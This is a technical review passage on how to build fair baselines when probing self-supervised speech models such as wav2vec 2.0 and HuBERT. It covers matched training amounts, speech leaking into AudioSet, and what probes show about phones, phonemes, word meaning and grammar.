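An out-of-domain baseline is fair only if it was trained as thoroughly as the target model. If it was trained on less data, the difference in scores reflects both the domain and the amount of data. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) uses a non-speech model trained on 600 hours of AudioSet as a baseline for models trained on 831 hours of Dutch, 960 hours of English and 100,000 hours of speech in 23 languages. The Dutch model was trained on modestly more audio than the baseline, but the multilingual model was trained on over 160 times as much.

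Matching the number of updates doesn't necessarily match the amount of audio. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025), in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, trained wav2vec 2.0 models separately on speech, music and environmental sounds, for 100,000 steps each. Every step used 256 clips, but the clips had different lengths:

| Corpus | Hours | Average clip | Passes through the corpus | Audio processed in training |
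|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 951 | 12.3 seconds | 92 | 88,000 hours |
| Music (FMA) | 588 | 19.9 seconds | 241 | 141,000 hours |
| Environmental sounds (AudioSet) | 622 | 9.8 seconds | 112 | 70,000 hours |

The last three columns are rough calculations from the published batch size, file counts and corpus sizes. The music model processed about twice as much audio as the environmental one in the same number of steps. Researchers can match hours, updates or total audio, but matching all three is difficult when the corpora have different clip lengths, so a study should report each.

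### Evidence that the baseline learned something

Training can also fail on unfamiliar data, even with the same settings. A baseline that learned very little will score about as low as an untrained model, which will look like evidence that the probed property requires training on speech. This could well happen if researchers tuned the settings on clean speech. *Self-supervised learning of speech representations with Dutch archival data* (2025) concludes that wav2vec 2.0 isn't robust to vocal music in its training data.

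The remedy is to test the baseline on the kind of data it was trained on. Orhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's activations to recognise nonsense words, musical genres and environmental sounds. Each model did best on the kind of sound it had trained on, and a model trained on a mixture did well on all three. They trained two models per corpus from different random starting points and got consistent results. In the 2021 study, the scene networks misclassified 64% of clips, which is poor but far better than the about 99% expected from guessing among 80 classes. The evidence for the 2022 non-speech model is less direct. That model predicted brain activity better than the untrained model did.

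Orhan and colleagues' main experiment gives even stronger evidence that their baselines had learned something. They played the models sequences of tones, syllables or environmental sounds, some of which repeated a pattern, and measured how well each model predicted a masked sound from the earlier ones. The music and environmental models learned to detect the patterns, but the speech model failed on all three kinds of sound, even syllables. Orhan and colleagues suggest that this is because speech rarely repeats itself. Phonemes in LibriSpeech averaged 0.75 on a measure of complexity that is lower for more repetitive sequences, while notes in a collection of music averaged 0.21.

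### Speech that leaks into the baseline

The baseline's training data should not contain the structure being probed, but this is hard to guarantee with everyday recordings. For example, *BYOL-S* (2022) lists AudioSet at 5,800 hours and its speech subset at 2,190 hours, or 38%.

Millet and colleagues filtered their AudioSet recordings to exclude speech and other human sounds, such as laughter and singing. Orhan and colleagues removed every AudioSet clip with a label related to speech or music. They then listened to 150 of the remaining clips and heard clear speech in 12 of them, or 8%. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. At 8%, the corpus would include about 50 hours of clips with some speech in them, not far below the 66 hours that Millet and King used to train each speech network.

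Millet and colleagues filtered out human sounds more strictly in 2022, but they used the same loosely labelled collection and don't report a listening check. Their non-speech corpus could therefore contain some speech as well. Annotators label what they notice in a clip, and a voice in the background is easy to miss.

Speech that leaks into the baseline's training data should raise its phoneme score, making the domain-specific gain look smaller and the benefit of general sound look larger. If some speech did leak into the 2022 baseline, the step of 0.002 from non-speech to speech is probably an underestimate, and part of the 0.006 step before it may be due to speech. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, use the music and environmental models as controls and warn that the environmental data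 were about 8% speech. English-trained models still did much better than these controls on phonemes, so leakage doesn't undermine that conclusion, but it is a bigger problem for a study that finds little or no difference.

### When speech and non-speech training give similar results

*Self-Supervised Convolutional Audio Models are Flexible Acoustic Feature Learners* (Ogg, 2025) found only small differences between networks trained on speech, non-speech audio, or both. The study used BYOL-A, a self-supervised method that alters each clip, for example by adding noise or stretching it, and trains a small convolutional network to give the altered versions the same representation. The speech set had about 5,000 hours of audio and the non-speech set about 5,200, with about 1.9 million clips in each. Each network made 100 passes through its data.

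Ogg then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on their activations, averaged over each clip. Two of the tasks were to recognise which of 35 words someone said and which of 110 people was speaking. Others involved environmental sounds, musical instruments, and detecting whether a film clip contained speech. The networks did well on most tasks whatever they had trained on, and training on the matching domain helped only slightly. The network trained on every domain scored near the top on every task, but it also had twice as much training as the others.

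The speech and non-speech networks also arranged sounds in similar ways. Ogg measured the distance between the representations of every pair of sounds and compared these distances across networks. The rank correlation was 0.88 between the speech and non-speech networks, but only 0.42 between the speech network and WavLM, a transformer trained on English speech. The two networks with the same architecture and objective but different training data were thus much more alike than the two trained on speech.

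Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent contradiction with the results from wav2vec 2.0. BYOL-A trains a network to ignore alterations to a whole clip, while wav2vec 2.0 is trained to predict a short masked stretch from its surroundings, a task that depends more on learning which sounds follow which. Telling 35 words apart is also easier than labelling every 20 milliseconds with a phoneme. Ogg limits the conclusion to this type of convolutional model and calls for similar tests of transformers.

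The non-speech data may also have contained speech. About 4,800 hours of it came from AudioSet, and the study doesn't describe removing speech from those recordings. If 38% of those hours came from clips with speech, the "non-speech" network was trained on about 1,800 hours of such clips, three times as much as the entire English corpus of the 2022 study. Such a network might well be able to recognise spoken words.

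The study also has no untrained baseline, so it can't show how much either network learned. Both networks could do well because training on general sound provides most of what is needed for these tasks, or because a random convolutional network already provides it. The correlation of 0.88 is ambiguous in the same way, since random layers roughly preserve distances and two untrained copies might also arrange sounds similarly. Adding an untrained copy would distinguish between these explanations, and retraining the non-speech network without the speech clips would show how much the leak contributed.

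## Speech sounds: what training adds to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) probed a HuBERT trained on LibriSpeech, one trained on non-speech recordings from AudioSet, and an untrained one with random weights, a baseline that Ogg's comparison lacked. Their test used speech sounds that would be grouped one way by how they sound and another way by the English language.

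### "Peak", "speak" and "beak"

A phone is a speech sound as people pronounce and hear it, and one phoneme can include several phones. The *l* of "milk" sounds different from the *l* of "lean", but no two English words differ only in which *l* they contain, so both belong to the phoneme /l/. Linguists write phones in square brackets and phonemes between slashes.

The /p/ in "peak" ends in a puff of air called aspiration, and linguists write the sound as [pʰ]. After an /s/, as in "speak", /p/ is pronounced without the puff, as a plain [p]. The /b/ in "beak" is often pronounced as a plain [p] too, so a listener who hears only that sound can't tell whether the phoneme is /p/ or /b/.

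| Word | Phone | Phoneme | Phonetic task | Phonemic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peak | [pʰ] | /p/ | aspirated | /p/ |
| speak | [p] | /p/ | unaspirated | /p/ |
| beak | [p] | /b/ | unaspirated | /b/ |

A phonetic probe has to separate "peak" from the other two words, and a phonemic probe has to separate "beak" from the other two. Martin and colleagues built the same tasks for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results across the three pairs. Their recordings came from a database of one person saying 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, each in isolation. They averaged the activations over the frames of each stop and trained probes at all seven convolutional and twelve transformer layers. Their input baseline was a log-mel representation, which gives the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands.

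A probe could take a shortcut on the phonemic task by labelling a stop /p/ whenever it is aspirated or follows an [s]. The stop's activations carry traces of the [s] because neighbouring sounds overlap in speech and the network mixes neighbouring frames. Martin and colleagues therefore added a confound class of other sounds that also follow [s] and precede a vowel. The probe, a linear softmax classifier, assigns each sound to one of the three classes.

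With this third class, [s] alone no longer identifies /p/, but a linear probe can still use it together with other cues. Suppose the activations record three facts as 0 or 1: whether the sound follows [s], whether it is aspirated, and whether it is a stop of the [p] type. These weights then solve the phonemic task:

| Sound | After [s] | Aspirated | [p]-type stop | /p/ score: after [s] + aspirated | /b/ score: ½ × stop | Confound score: 2 × (after [s] − stop) |
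|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "peak" | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0.5 | −2 |
| "speak" | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0.5 | 0 |
| "beak" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.5** | −2 |
| Confound | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** |

The correct class has the highest score in every row, although none of the three facts is the phoneme itself. A high phonemic score is therefore weak evidence that a network has an abstract category for /p/. Martin and colleagues warn that confounds may remain.

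They measured success with ROC/AUC. For two classes, this is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With three classes, the final score is an average over the three pairs, weighted by how common the classes are. If the classes are equally common and a probe separates the confound class perfectly but guesses between /p/ and /b/, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. A score well above 0.5 may therefore be weak evidence that the probe can distinguish the stops, and it would help to see the result for /p/ and /b/ alone.

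### Results at full size

In all three networks, both scores rose from near chance to high within the first few convolutional layers, then dropped at the end of the convolutional part. They rose again to nearly perfect in the transformer layers of the two trained networks. The random transformer layers scored far lower but still above chance, and Martin and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to random projection into many dimensions.

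Training clearly helped, but this comparison can't show whether training on speech helped more than training on other sounds, because both trained networks score at the ceiling. The task might be too easy for them because a probe on 768 dimensions and three classes has 2,304 weights to fit, the training and test recordings come from the same voice, and some speech may have leaked into the AudioSet recordings.

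### Choosing a smaller number of dimensions

To get below the ceiling, Martin and colleagues reduced the activations to their first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They chose the number of components using four separate control tasks, because choosing the number that gave the largest difference between the networks would have been circular.

A representation of speech sounds should pass the two positive controls, which are to tell consonants from vowels and to tell vowels with primary stress from unstressed ones. It should fail the two negative controls. In these, the probe receives the activation for a vowel and has to say whether the sound four places earlier, or four places later, is a consonant or a vowel. A probe that succeeds at this has access to information about the wider word, which might let it identify the stop indirectly. For d components,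 the control score is

S(d) = Σ over layers of (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the ROC/AUC scores on the positive controls and N₁ and N₂ those on the negative ones. Suppose that at one layer 16 components give 0.95 and 0.90 on the positive controls and 0.55 on each negative one. That layer contributes 0.75. If 128 components give 0.99 and 0.97 on the positive controls but 0.75 on each negative one, the contribution falls to 0.46, so the smaller size is better.

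Martin and colleagues tried numbers of dimensions that were powers of two and kept the best for each model, which was 16 for the speech and random networks and 8 for the non-speech network. They kept all 80 dimensions of the log-mel features because these features did poorly on the positive controls.

At these sizes, the speech network did better than the other two. Its second-to-last convolutional layer encoded the stop contrasts about as well as the log-mel features, and the next layer added the broad distinctions, such as consonant versus vowel, that the log-mel features lacked. The random network also encoded the broad distinctions in its late convolutional layers, but not the stop contrasts. The architecture is therefore enough to separate broad classes of speech sounds, but finer contrasts depend much more on training.

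The comparison between the two trained networks is less reliable because the probe on the speech network had 16 inputs and the probe on the non-speech network had 8. Some of the speech network's lead may come from the extra dimensions, and testing every network at both sizes would show how much. The comparison between the speech network and the random network is fairer because both had 16 dimensions.

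The reduced test also measures something slightly different, because principal components capture the directions of greatest variation, which aren't always the most useful for telling stops apart. The full-size probe had already detected the contrast almost perfectly in the non-speech network, so the reduction must have removed information that was there. Training on speech therefore made the contrast more prominent in the network's activations.

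### Why did the random network do better on phonemes?

The random and non-speech networks scored higher on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one. Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite, because neither network had been trained to predict speech, and earlier phonetic research suggested that the stops of "speak" and "beak" are acoustically similar.

They suspect that the speaker is responsible. If this person's vocal cords start vibrating early in /b/, the word "beak" begins with a true [b], and the group meant to contain only plain [p] contains two different sounds. That makes the phonetic task harder. It also makes the phonemic task easier, because the vibration alone would separate /b/ from both kinds of /p/. Random layers preserve acoustic differences like this one, so they could do well on the phonemic task without any knowledge of English. Recordings from many speakers would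 test the explanation.

With only 16 components, the speech network's late convolutional and early transformer layers also did better on phonemes than on phones. Since a random network did too, at least part of this advantage probably comes from the recordings, and the advantage alone is not good evidence of abstract categories. In the later transformer layers, the phonetic scores gradually caught up. Martin and colleagues hadn't expected this trend either, but they suggest that phonetic detail is more useful there for predicting masked frames of 20 milliseconds.

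### Curves across layers

Studies of speech models often plot a score against depth and interpret where the curve peaks. The architecture alone might produce such a curve, since each layer mixes in more context than the one below. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) checked this in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* by comparing eleven trained models with randomly initialised networks of 7 convolutional and 12 or 24 transformer layers.

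Their method was canonical correlation analysis, a relative of the linear probe. Given activations x and a target y, it first finds the two weighted sums that correlate most strongly:

v₁, w₁ = the v and w that maximise corr(v · x, w · y)

It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of all these correlations on held-out data, with a maximum of 1. One target was a spectrogram with 80 mel bands. Another was the phone's identity, written as a list of 39 numbers with a 1 for the correct phone and 0 for the rest.

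The activations of the random networks changed little from layer to layer. But in wav2vec 2.0, the phone score peaked in the intermediate layers and dropped towards the top, and in HuBERT it was highest in later layers. Pasad and colleagues concluded that these trends come from pretraining. The one trend they found in the random networks was that similarity to the mel spectrogram varied across the convolutional layers, which they think is because convolution resembles the filtering that produces mel features. But the random networks' correlations with the spectrogram were only as high as the lowest among the trained models.

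The random networks rule out the architecture as the sole cause of the peaks. They don't show that the peaks require training on speech, because training on any kind of sound might organise the layers in a similar way. Martin and colleagues' results hint at this, because their non-speech HuBERT also did slightly worse on the stops in its last layers.

### What appears early in training

Tanibata and colleagues probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 for several properties of speech besides phonemes. These are F1 scores at the best layer:

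| Property | After 100 steps | HuBERT, end | wav2vec 2.0, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme identity, 38 classes | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Which syllable has the stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Phoneme boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Even allowing for the different chance levels, phoneme identity depends most on training. The stress result is the least certain because it comes from under five minutes of speech. Training also makes some information harder for a probe to recover. At the end of training, a probe explained about 90% of the variation in pitch, measured in hertz, at HuBERT's first layer but only 69% at its eighth.

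HuBERT's progress varied by type of sound. By the end, F1 was 0.82 for nasals such as /m/ and 0.81 for fricatives such as /s/, but only 0.71 for stops, the lowest of any type. The task was to pick one phoneme out of 38, which is much harder than the three-way choice that Martin and colleagues' trained networks made nearly perfectly.

Tanibata and colleagues point out that they had no non-speech control, so their curves can't separate learning about speech from learning about sound in general. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control, comparing checkpoints of a wav2vec 2.0 trained on Dutch with checkpoints of one trained on environmental sounds. The Dutch model overtook the other on most linguistic measures, including those for phones, only after about 10,000 training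 steps.

By 10,000 steps, the F1 score of Tanibata and colleagues' HuBERT had risen from 0.13–0.25 to 0.5–0.6 for every type of phoneme. If it developed at a similar pace to the Dutch model, a large share of its gain over an untrained network came from things it could also have learned from other sounds. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different measures, languages and amounts of audio per step.

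### Training on another language

A network trained on another language is a narrower baseline than one trained on environmental sounds. It has already learned about voices, syllables and many of the same consonants and vowels, so anything the target model adds should be specific to the language. The evidence so far suggests that the training language has no effect on information about the speaker, a slight effect on most phones and a large effect on a few contrasts.

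The widest comparison comes from Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*. They tested five wav2vec 2.0 models on English, French, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Four of the models were each trained on one of the first four languages, and the fifth was untrained. The linear probes were trained on about 25,000 examples and tested on 10,000, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point.

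Matching the training language to the test language made no difference to speaker identification. Accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4 and lower in layers 5 to 9. In the top two layers, the French model did worse than the untrained one, which Gubian and colleagues couldn't explain. Someone who probed only the top of that model might conclude that training on speech removes most information about the speaker.

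For phones, the matched model consistently had higher accuracy than the others, but usually by a small amount. The difference appeared around layers 4 to 6, where accuracy kept rising in the matched model and levelled off or fell in the others. Results were similar for lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Tones were harder to decode than phones in almost every case, although each language had only four to six tones and at least 38 phones.

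The models were also trained on different amounts of speech, from 960 hours for English to 13,000 for Vietnamese. The matched advantage was strongest for Vietnamese, which may reflect the amount and variety of its data. The amount can't explain the whole pattern, because the English model did best on English despite having the least training data. However, its training data and the English test recordings both came from LibriSpeech, so the similar recording style may have helped it.

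Gubian and colleagues also asked whether different kinds of information occupy separate directions in the activations. They found the main directions that distinguish phones, removed the directions that distinguish speakers, and measured how much of the variation between phones was left. Most of it remained, whichever language the model was trained on. The separation between tones and phones depended more on the test language. It was clearest for Mandarin and least clear for Thai, and the languages rank in the same order by how independently tones and phones occur in the test recordings. Tones and speakers were separated best when the model had been trained on the tonal language it was tested on.

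### Where the training language matters most

*What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* also reports that its Dutch model had a small advantage over the English and multilingual ones when probes had to identify 37 Dutch phones from speakers who were not in the probes' training data. All the models were about equally accurate at the end of the convolutional part, and the Dutch model's advantage appeared in the transformer.

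The small advantage makes sense because Dutch shares most of its phones with English and other European languages. Some vowels more specific to Dutch, such as those written *uu*, *eu* and *ui*, stood out more clearly in the Dutch model. The multilingual model was trained on 4,500 hours of Dutch, over five times as much as the Dutch model, but still trailed it on most measures. The amount of Dutch in the training data is therefore not the only factor, and the other 22 languages may take up some of the network's capacity.

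The advantage was clear when the study fitted a linear transformation to the phone labels, as a probe does. It was less clear in the main principal components and in an ABX test, which compares distances between whole activation vectors. The study suggests that the language-specific information occupies a small part of the activations, so a probe can find it even though it has little effect on overall distances. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since Millet and Dunbar, who found no language-specific space in wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, relied on distances, while Gubian and colleagues used probes. It can't explain all the disagreement, because Millet and colleagues did find a language effect with an ABX test, and Orhan and colleagues found a clear gap between English and French training in how vowels are arranged.

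The Dutch model's lead was larger on conversations than on audiobooks. Its training data included conversation, while the English model was trained only on audiobooks and the multilingual model on parliamentary debates. Part of the apparent effect of language is therefore an effect of speaking style.

The study also trained each model further to transcribe Dutch, using 78 hours of labelled speech. On read speech, the word error rate was 43.5% for the non-speech model, 21.5% for the English one, 12.7% for the multilingual one and 10.4% for the Dutch one. Pretraining on English instead of non-speech audio cut the error rate by 22 points, and pretraining on Dutch instead of English cut it by another 11. The non-speech model had less pretraining audio than the English one, so the 22-point drop somewhat overstates the benefit of speech. The English model had more pretraining audio than the Dutch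 one, so the amount of audio can't explain the 11-point drop.

The sharpest contrast between individual features comes from Hindi. Hindi uses aspiration to distinguish words, while in English it mostly depends on a sound's position; the /p/ is aspirated in "peak" but not in "speak". Rodriguez and colleagues trained probes on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English and on a copy trained further on 4,200 hours of Hindi. At the best layer, the Hindi model was 25% more accurate at distinguishing aspirated from unaspirated Hindi consonants. The two models did equally well on voicing, which separates /t/ from /d/, and on whether the tongue touches the teeth or curls back.

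English-speaking adults show the reverse pattern. They find aspiration the easiest of the three Hindi contrasts and tongue position the hardest. The Hindi model had also received more training overall, though extra training alone wouldn't obviously help only with aspiration.

A contrast absent from the training language may still be easy to recognize if it is acoustically distinctive. In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained seven pretrained models to transcribe Gǀui and West ǃXoon, two languages of southern Africa with dozens of click consonants. All seven made fewer errors on clicks than on other sounds. The best results came from HuBERT models pretrained only on English, which has no click phonemes.

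Clicks are also easy for people to identify, so their distinctive sound may explain much of the result. Taguchi and colleagues changed the models' weights during this training and had no untrained or non-speech baseline. Their results show that the models can learn clicks quickly, but not that English pretraining had already made clicks identifiable by a probe.

### Which sounds can follow which

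Languages also restrict how sounds combine. English words can begin with *tr* and *sl*, but not with *tl* and hardly ever with *sr*. When people hear a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/, they tend to hear /r/ after /t/ and /l/ after /s/. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (*Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, 2024) tested whether wav2vec 2.0 has the same bias. They synthesised a series of sounds ranging from /l/ to /r/ in eleven steps and placed them after /t/ or /s/ in invented syllables.

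For an ambiguous sound X, they measured how close its activation was to those of a clear /r/ and a clear /l/:

similarity to R = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

where D is the cosine distance. If X is at a distance of 0.2 from the clear /r/ and 0.3 from the clear /l/, its similarity to R is 0.6. The measure of bias is how much higher this similarity is after /t/ than after /s/ for the same step between /l/ and /r/.

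The wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English speech showed the bias from about the fourth or fifth transformer layer, and a version further trained on transcription showed it more strongly. The untrained network and a network trained on non-speech sounds did not show it.

An ordinary probe would not have revealed this difference. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also trained probes to tell clear examples of /l/ and /r/ apart. These scored between 90% and 99% on all the trained networks, including the non-speech one, and between 62% and 71% on the untrained ones. Learning to separate /l/ from /r/ therefore takes training on sound, though not necessarily on speech, while using the neighbouring consonant to interpret an unclear sound seems to require training on speech.

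The experiment covers one pair of sounds, and de Heer Kloots and Zuidema call it exploratory. It also doesn't test a model trained on another language, so it can't show that the bias comes from English. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on a language in which words often begin with *tl* or *sr* would be a good baseline, because it should lack the bias if the bias is learned from English.

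## Words, meaning and grammar in speech models

A speech model can appear to represent the fact that a hunting dog is a kind of dog when it has only detected the syllable shared by "hunting dog" and "dog". Word proximity can be a similar shortcut for grammar, because grammatically related words are usually close together. Testing a claim about meaning or grammar therefore requires baseline models that can use these shortcuts without having learned the language. Orhan and colleagues (2026) used one kind of probe for phonemes, nouns and sentences to compare wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English with untrained models and with models trained on French, music or environmental sounds.

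### The structural probe

The probe extends Hewitt and Manning's, which learns a matrix B to match distances in a parse tree. Orhan and colleagues allow any target distance dᵢⱼ between items i and j, whose activations are hᵢ and hⱼ:

B̂ = the B that minimises Σ | ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² − dᵢⱼ |

The sum runs over all pairs. Multiplying by B is a linear map, which can drop some directions in the activations and stretch others. The probe uses squared distances because they can match distances in a tree exactly. If each link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to the rest, the squared lengths add up along any path by Pythagoras' theorem. In "The dog barks", the three words could be at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). "The" and "barks" are two links apart, and their squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2.

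Only the items and the target distances change from one structure to the next:

| Structure | Items | Target distance |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | Vowels in spoken sentences | Number of articulatory features, such as lip rounding, on which two vowels differ (0 to 12) |
| Word meaning | Nouns spoken on their own | Number of links between two nouns in WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into kinds and sub-kinds |
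| Grammar | Words in a spoken sentence | Number of links between two words in the parse tree |

The score is the correlation between the target distances and the probe's distances on held-out data. Orhan and colleagues mostly used rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of distances rank the pairs in the same order. They generated all the recordings with a speech synthesiser, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the models handle different speakers.

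### Vowels

For phonemes, an English model scored 0.75 and an untrained one scored 0.2. The models trained on French, music and environmental sounds also did poorly. Of these, only two larger French models beat the smallest English model, which has 30 million parameters. Most of the English model's score therefore depends on training, and training on other sounds is not enough. The gap between English and French is larger than in most of the phone-classification studies, perhaps because this score depends on all the distances between vowels, not just on whether the model can tell them apart.

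Orhan and colleagues conclude that the model has a subspace in which vowels are arranged by how the mouth produces them. The probe could score well even if the model did not arrange vowels this way. If one linear map can recover which vowel is present, a second can move each vowel to a position given by its articulatory features, and the two combined are still a single linear map. Because the same vowels occur in the training and test sentences, the probe can learn a position for each. Holding some vowels out of training and testing the probe on them would test whether the arrangement comes from the model or from the probe.

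### Nouns that sound related

The nouns did get a stricter split, with a fifth of each category kept for testing, so the probe had to place words it hadn't trained on. The scores were much lower. These are the correlations at the best layer (here Orhan and colleagues list Pearson correlations, which use the distances themselves and not just their order):

| Size of wav2vec 2.0 | Environmental sounds | Music | French | English |
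|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 0.044 | 0.080 | – | 0.080 |
| 94 million | 0.065 | 0.070 | – | 0.104 |
| 315 million | – | – | 0.126 | 0.147 |

At 30 million parameters, the model trained on music scored as well as the one trained on English. At 94 million, the music model reached about two thirds of the English model's score, and at 315 million, the French model reached 86% of the English model's score. Only models of the same size should be compared, because size also affects the score. For example, the 315-million-parameter French model scored higher than the 94-million-parameter English one. Text models scored far higher, with 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.42 for Llama 2 7B.

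A network trained on music can't have learned what English nouns mean, so Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' score to acoustic cues. Related nouns, such as "dog" and "hunting dog" or "biology" and "geology", often share sounds. Without the music and environmental baselines, a score of 0.104 that rose during training would have looked like weak but real evidence that the speech models had learned meaning.

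A second test was more favourable to the English models. Orhan and colleagues classified each noun by its five nearest neighbours, using 187 categories of more than 100 words each. The 94-million-parameter English model did better than the environmental-sound model on 167 categories (89%), and its F1 score was about 0.1 higher on average. They see this as a modest but significant sign of meaning. However, a model trained on English should also be better at recognising endings such as "-ology", which would help it group the names of sciences without encoding what the words mean. The French model would have been a better comparison, since it has also learned to process speech. The categories also overlap (every mammal is an animal), so the 167 wins are weaker evidence than they would be if the categories were independent.

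Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) also found that sound dominates, in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*. They compared pairs of words that sound similar, like "dog" and "dig", with synonyms, like "dog" and "puppy". At every layer of six speech models, the similar-sounding pairs had more similar activations than the synonyms. The synonyms still had more similar activations than random pairs, but the study did not include an untrained or non-speech model, so it is unclear how much of that similarity came from sound.

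Choi and colleagues also examined a task in which models classify what a speaker wants, such as turning on the bathroom lights. Researchers had used this task to measure understanding, and speech models had scored over 99% on one popular dataset. A decision tree given only the number of times each word appeared in a command scored 100% on the same dataset. This input baseline had the advantage of starting from correct transcripts, but its score shows that a model can do well on the task just by recognising words.

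Distances between whole activation vectors can miss information that occupies only a few dimensions, as the phone results for Dutch suggested. Huo and Dunbar therefore used a linear probe and tried to separate a word's identity from its sound. For each phoneme, they estimated the average activation (with a little regularisation) and subtracted it from every frame with that phoneme. This reduced a phoneme probe's accuracy in the middle layers from around 85% to under 30%. A probe choosing among 8,217 words lost little accuracy, and in the best layers it still got about 90% of frames right.

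Removing runs of three phonemes lowered accuracy more, but for words of three to six phonemes the best layers still scored well above the 50.3% from guessing the most common word for each run. A single 20-millisecond frame therefore carries information about the whole word. Huo and Dunbar caution that this doesn't show what, if anything, the model encodes about the word beyond its identity. The experiment also had no untrained or non-speech baseline, so it can't show how much of this result depends on training on speech.

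### Parse trees and word order

Speech models come much closer to text models on grammar. The 94-million-parameter English model scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.82 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the models trained on French, music and environmental sounds also scored fairly high, although the last two had no training on language apart from some speech that leaked into the environmental recordings.

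Orhan and colleagues traced this to the measure. A model can score well even if the probe finds little more than word order, as happened with ELMo's random layer. In "The dog chased a small cat", linking each word to the next gives three of the five grammatical links. Across all 15 word pairs, the rank correlation between distance in the sentence and distance in the syntax tree is 0.60. Any network that mixes neighbouring sounds will tend to give neighbouring words similar activations, so it can provide this word-order information without encoding any grammar.

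They therefore compared each model's distances with both a simple chain of words and the parse tree. The baseline models matched the chain about as well as the tree, while the English models matched the tree better. This comparison is much better evidence of grammar than the score of 0.76, and would be easy to add to any study that uses a structural probe.

Probes of text models also favor nearby words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and BERT-large and found that the probes were more likely to link words that were closer together. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 at a distance of three words. For words ten levels deep in a parse tree, the probes did little better than the original activations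 without a linear map.

On ordinary sentences the probes were still far more accurate than the original activations, so Diego-Simón and colleagues don't dismiss the method. Their results suggest that reporting scores separately for long links would show any gain from training more clearly, because an average over all pairs or links includes many short ones, on which a model trained on music can also do well.

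Another shortcut is to recognise individual words. "The" nearly always belongs with a noun that follows it, so a model that can identify "the" can beat the chain without representing the whole sentence. Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023), in *Wave to Syntax*, tested something similar with two text baselines. They predicted how many levels a sentence's parse tree has from the average of a speech model's activations, and compared the result with predictions from the number of words and from an unordered list of the words.

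Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so word count alone helps predict tree depth. When Shen and colleagues added word count to the activations, the middle layers of the speech models did better than the word list. On a second test, which compared the shapes of trees, the middle layers came close to BERT. Shen and colleagues still conclude that most of the grammatical information in the speech models is tied to word identity. Orhan and colleagues' experiment has no equivalent baseline, but one could be built by giving the structural probe each word's identity and position, then measuring what the activations add.

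### Nine structures in six Dutch models

For their 2026 study of Dutch checkpoints, de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models on the same 831 hours of speech: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two from HuBERT's first round of training and two from its second. The two models in each pair started from different random weights. As a baseline, they used one of the environmental-sound models, and its checkpoints, that Orhan, Boubenec and King had trained for their study of repeating patterns.

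All the test recordings came from one man reading audiobooks, which prevents differences between speakers from affecting the results but leaves open how well they apply to other voices. The nine tests were:

| Structure | Test |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | Whether distances between activations match distances between MFCCs |
| Phones | Whether 37 phones form separate clusters |
| Syllable types | Whether 20 patterns, such as consonant–vowel, form clusters |
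| Syllable forms | Whether 100 individual syllables form clusters |
| Word forms | Whether 250 words form clusters |
| Word meaning | Whether distances between words match those between text-based word vectors |
| Homophones | Whether two uses of one word are closer than words that sound the same |
| Part of speech | Whether nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs form clusters |
| Grammar | Share of correct links in the tree from a structural probe |

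For the clusters, de Heer Kloots and colleagues first fitted a linear map that pulls the categories apart, then measured the result on held-out examples with the silhouette score. If an example's average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

An example with a = 1 and b = 3 scores 0.67, and one halfway between two clusters scores 0. The researchers preferred this score to accuracy because it is more sensitive to small differences between checkpoints. It keeps changing as clusters move further apart, whereas accuracy stops changing once a probe gets everything right.

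The tests for syllable types and parts of speech used syllables and words that weren't in the data the map was fitted to, so a model couldn't score well just by having a distinct vector for each word, as an untrained text model does.

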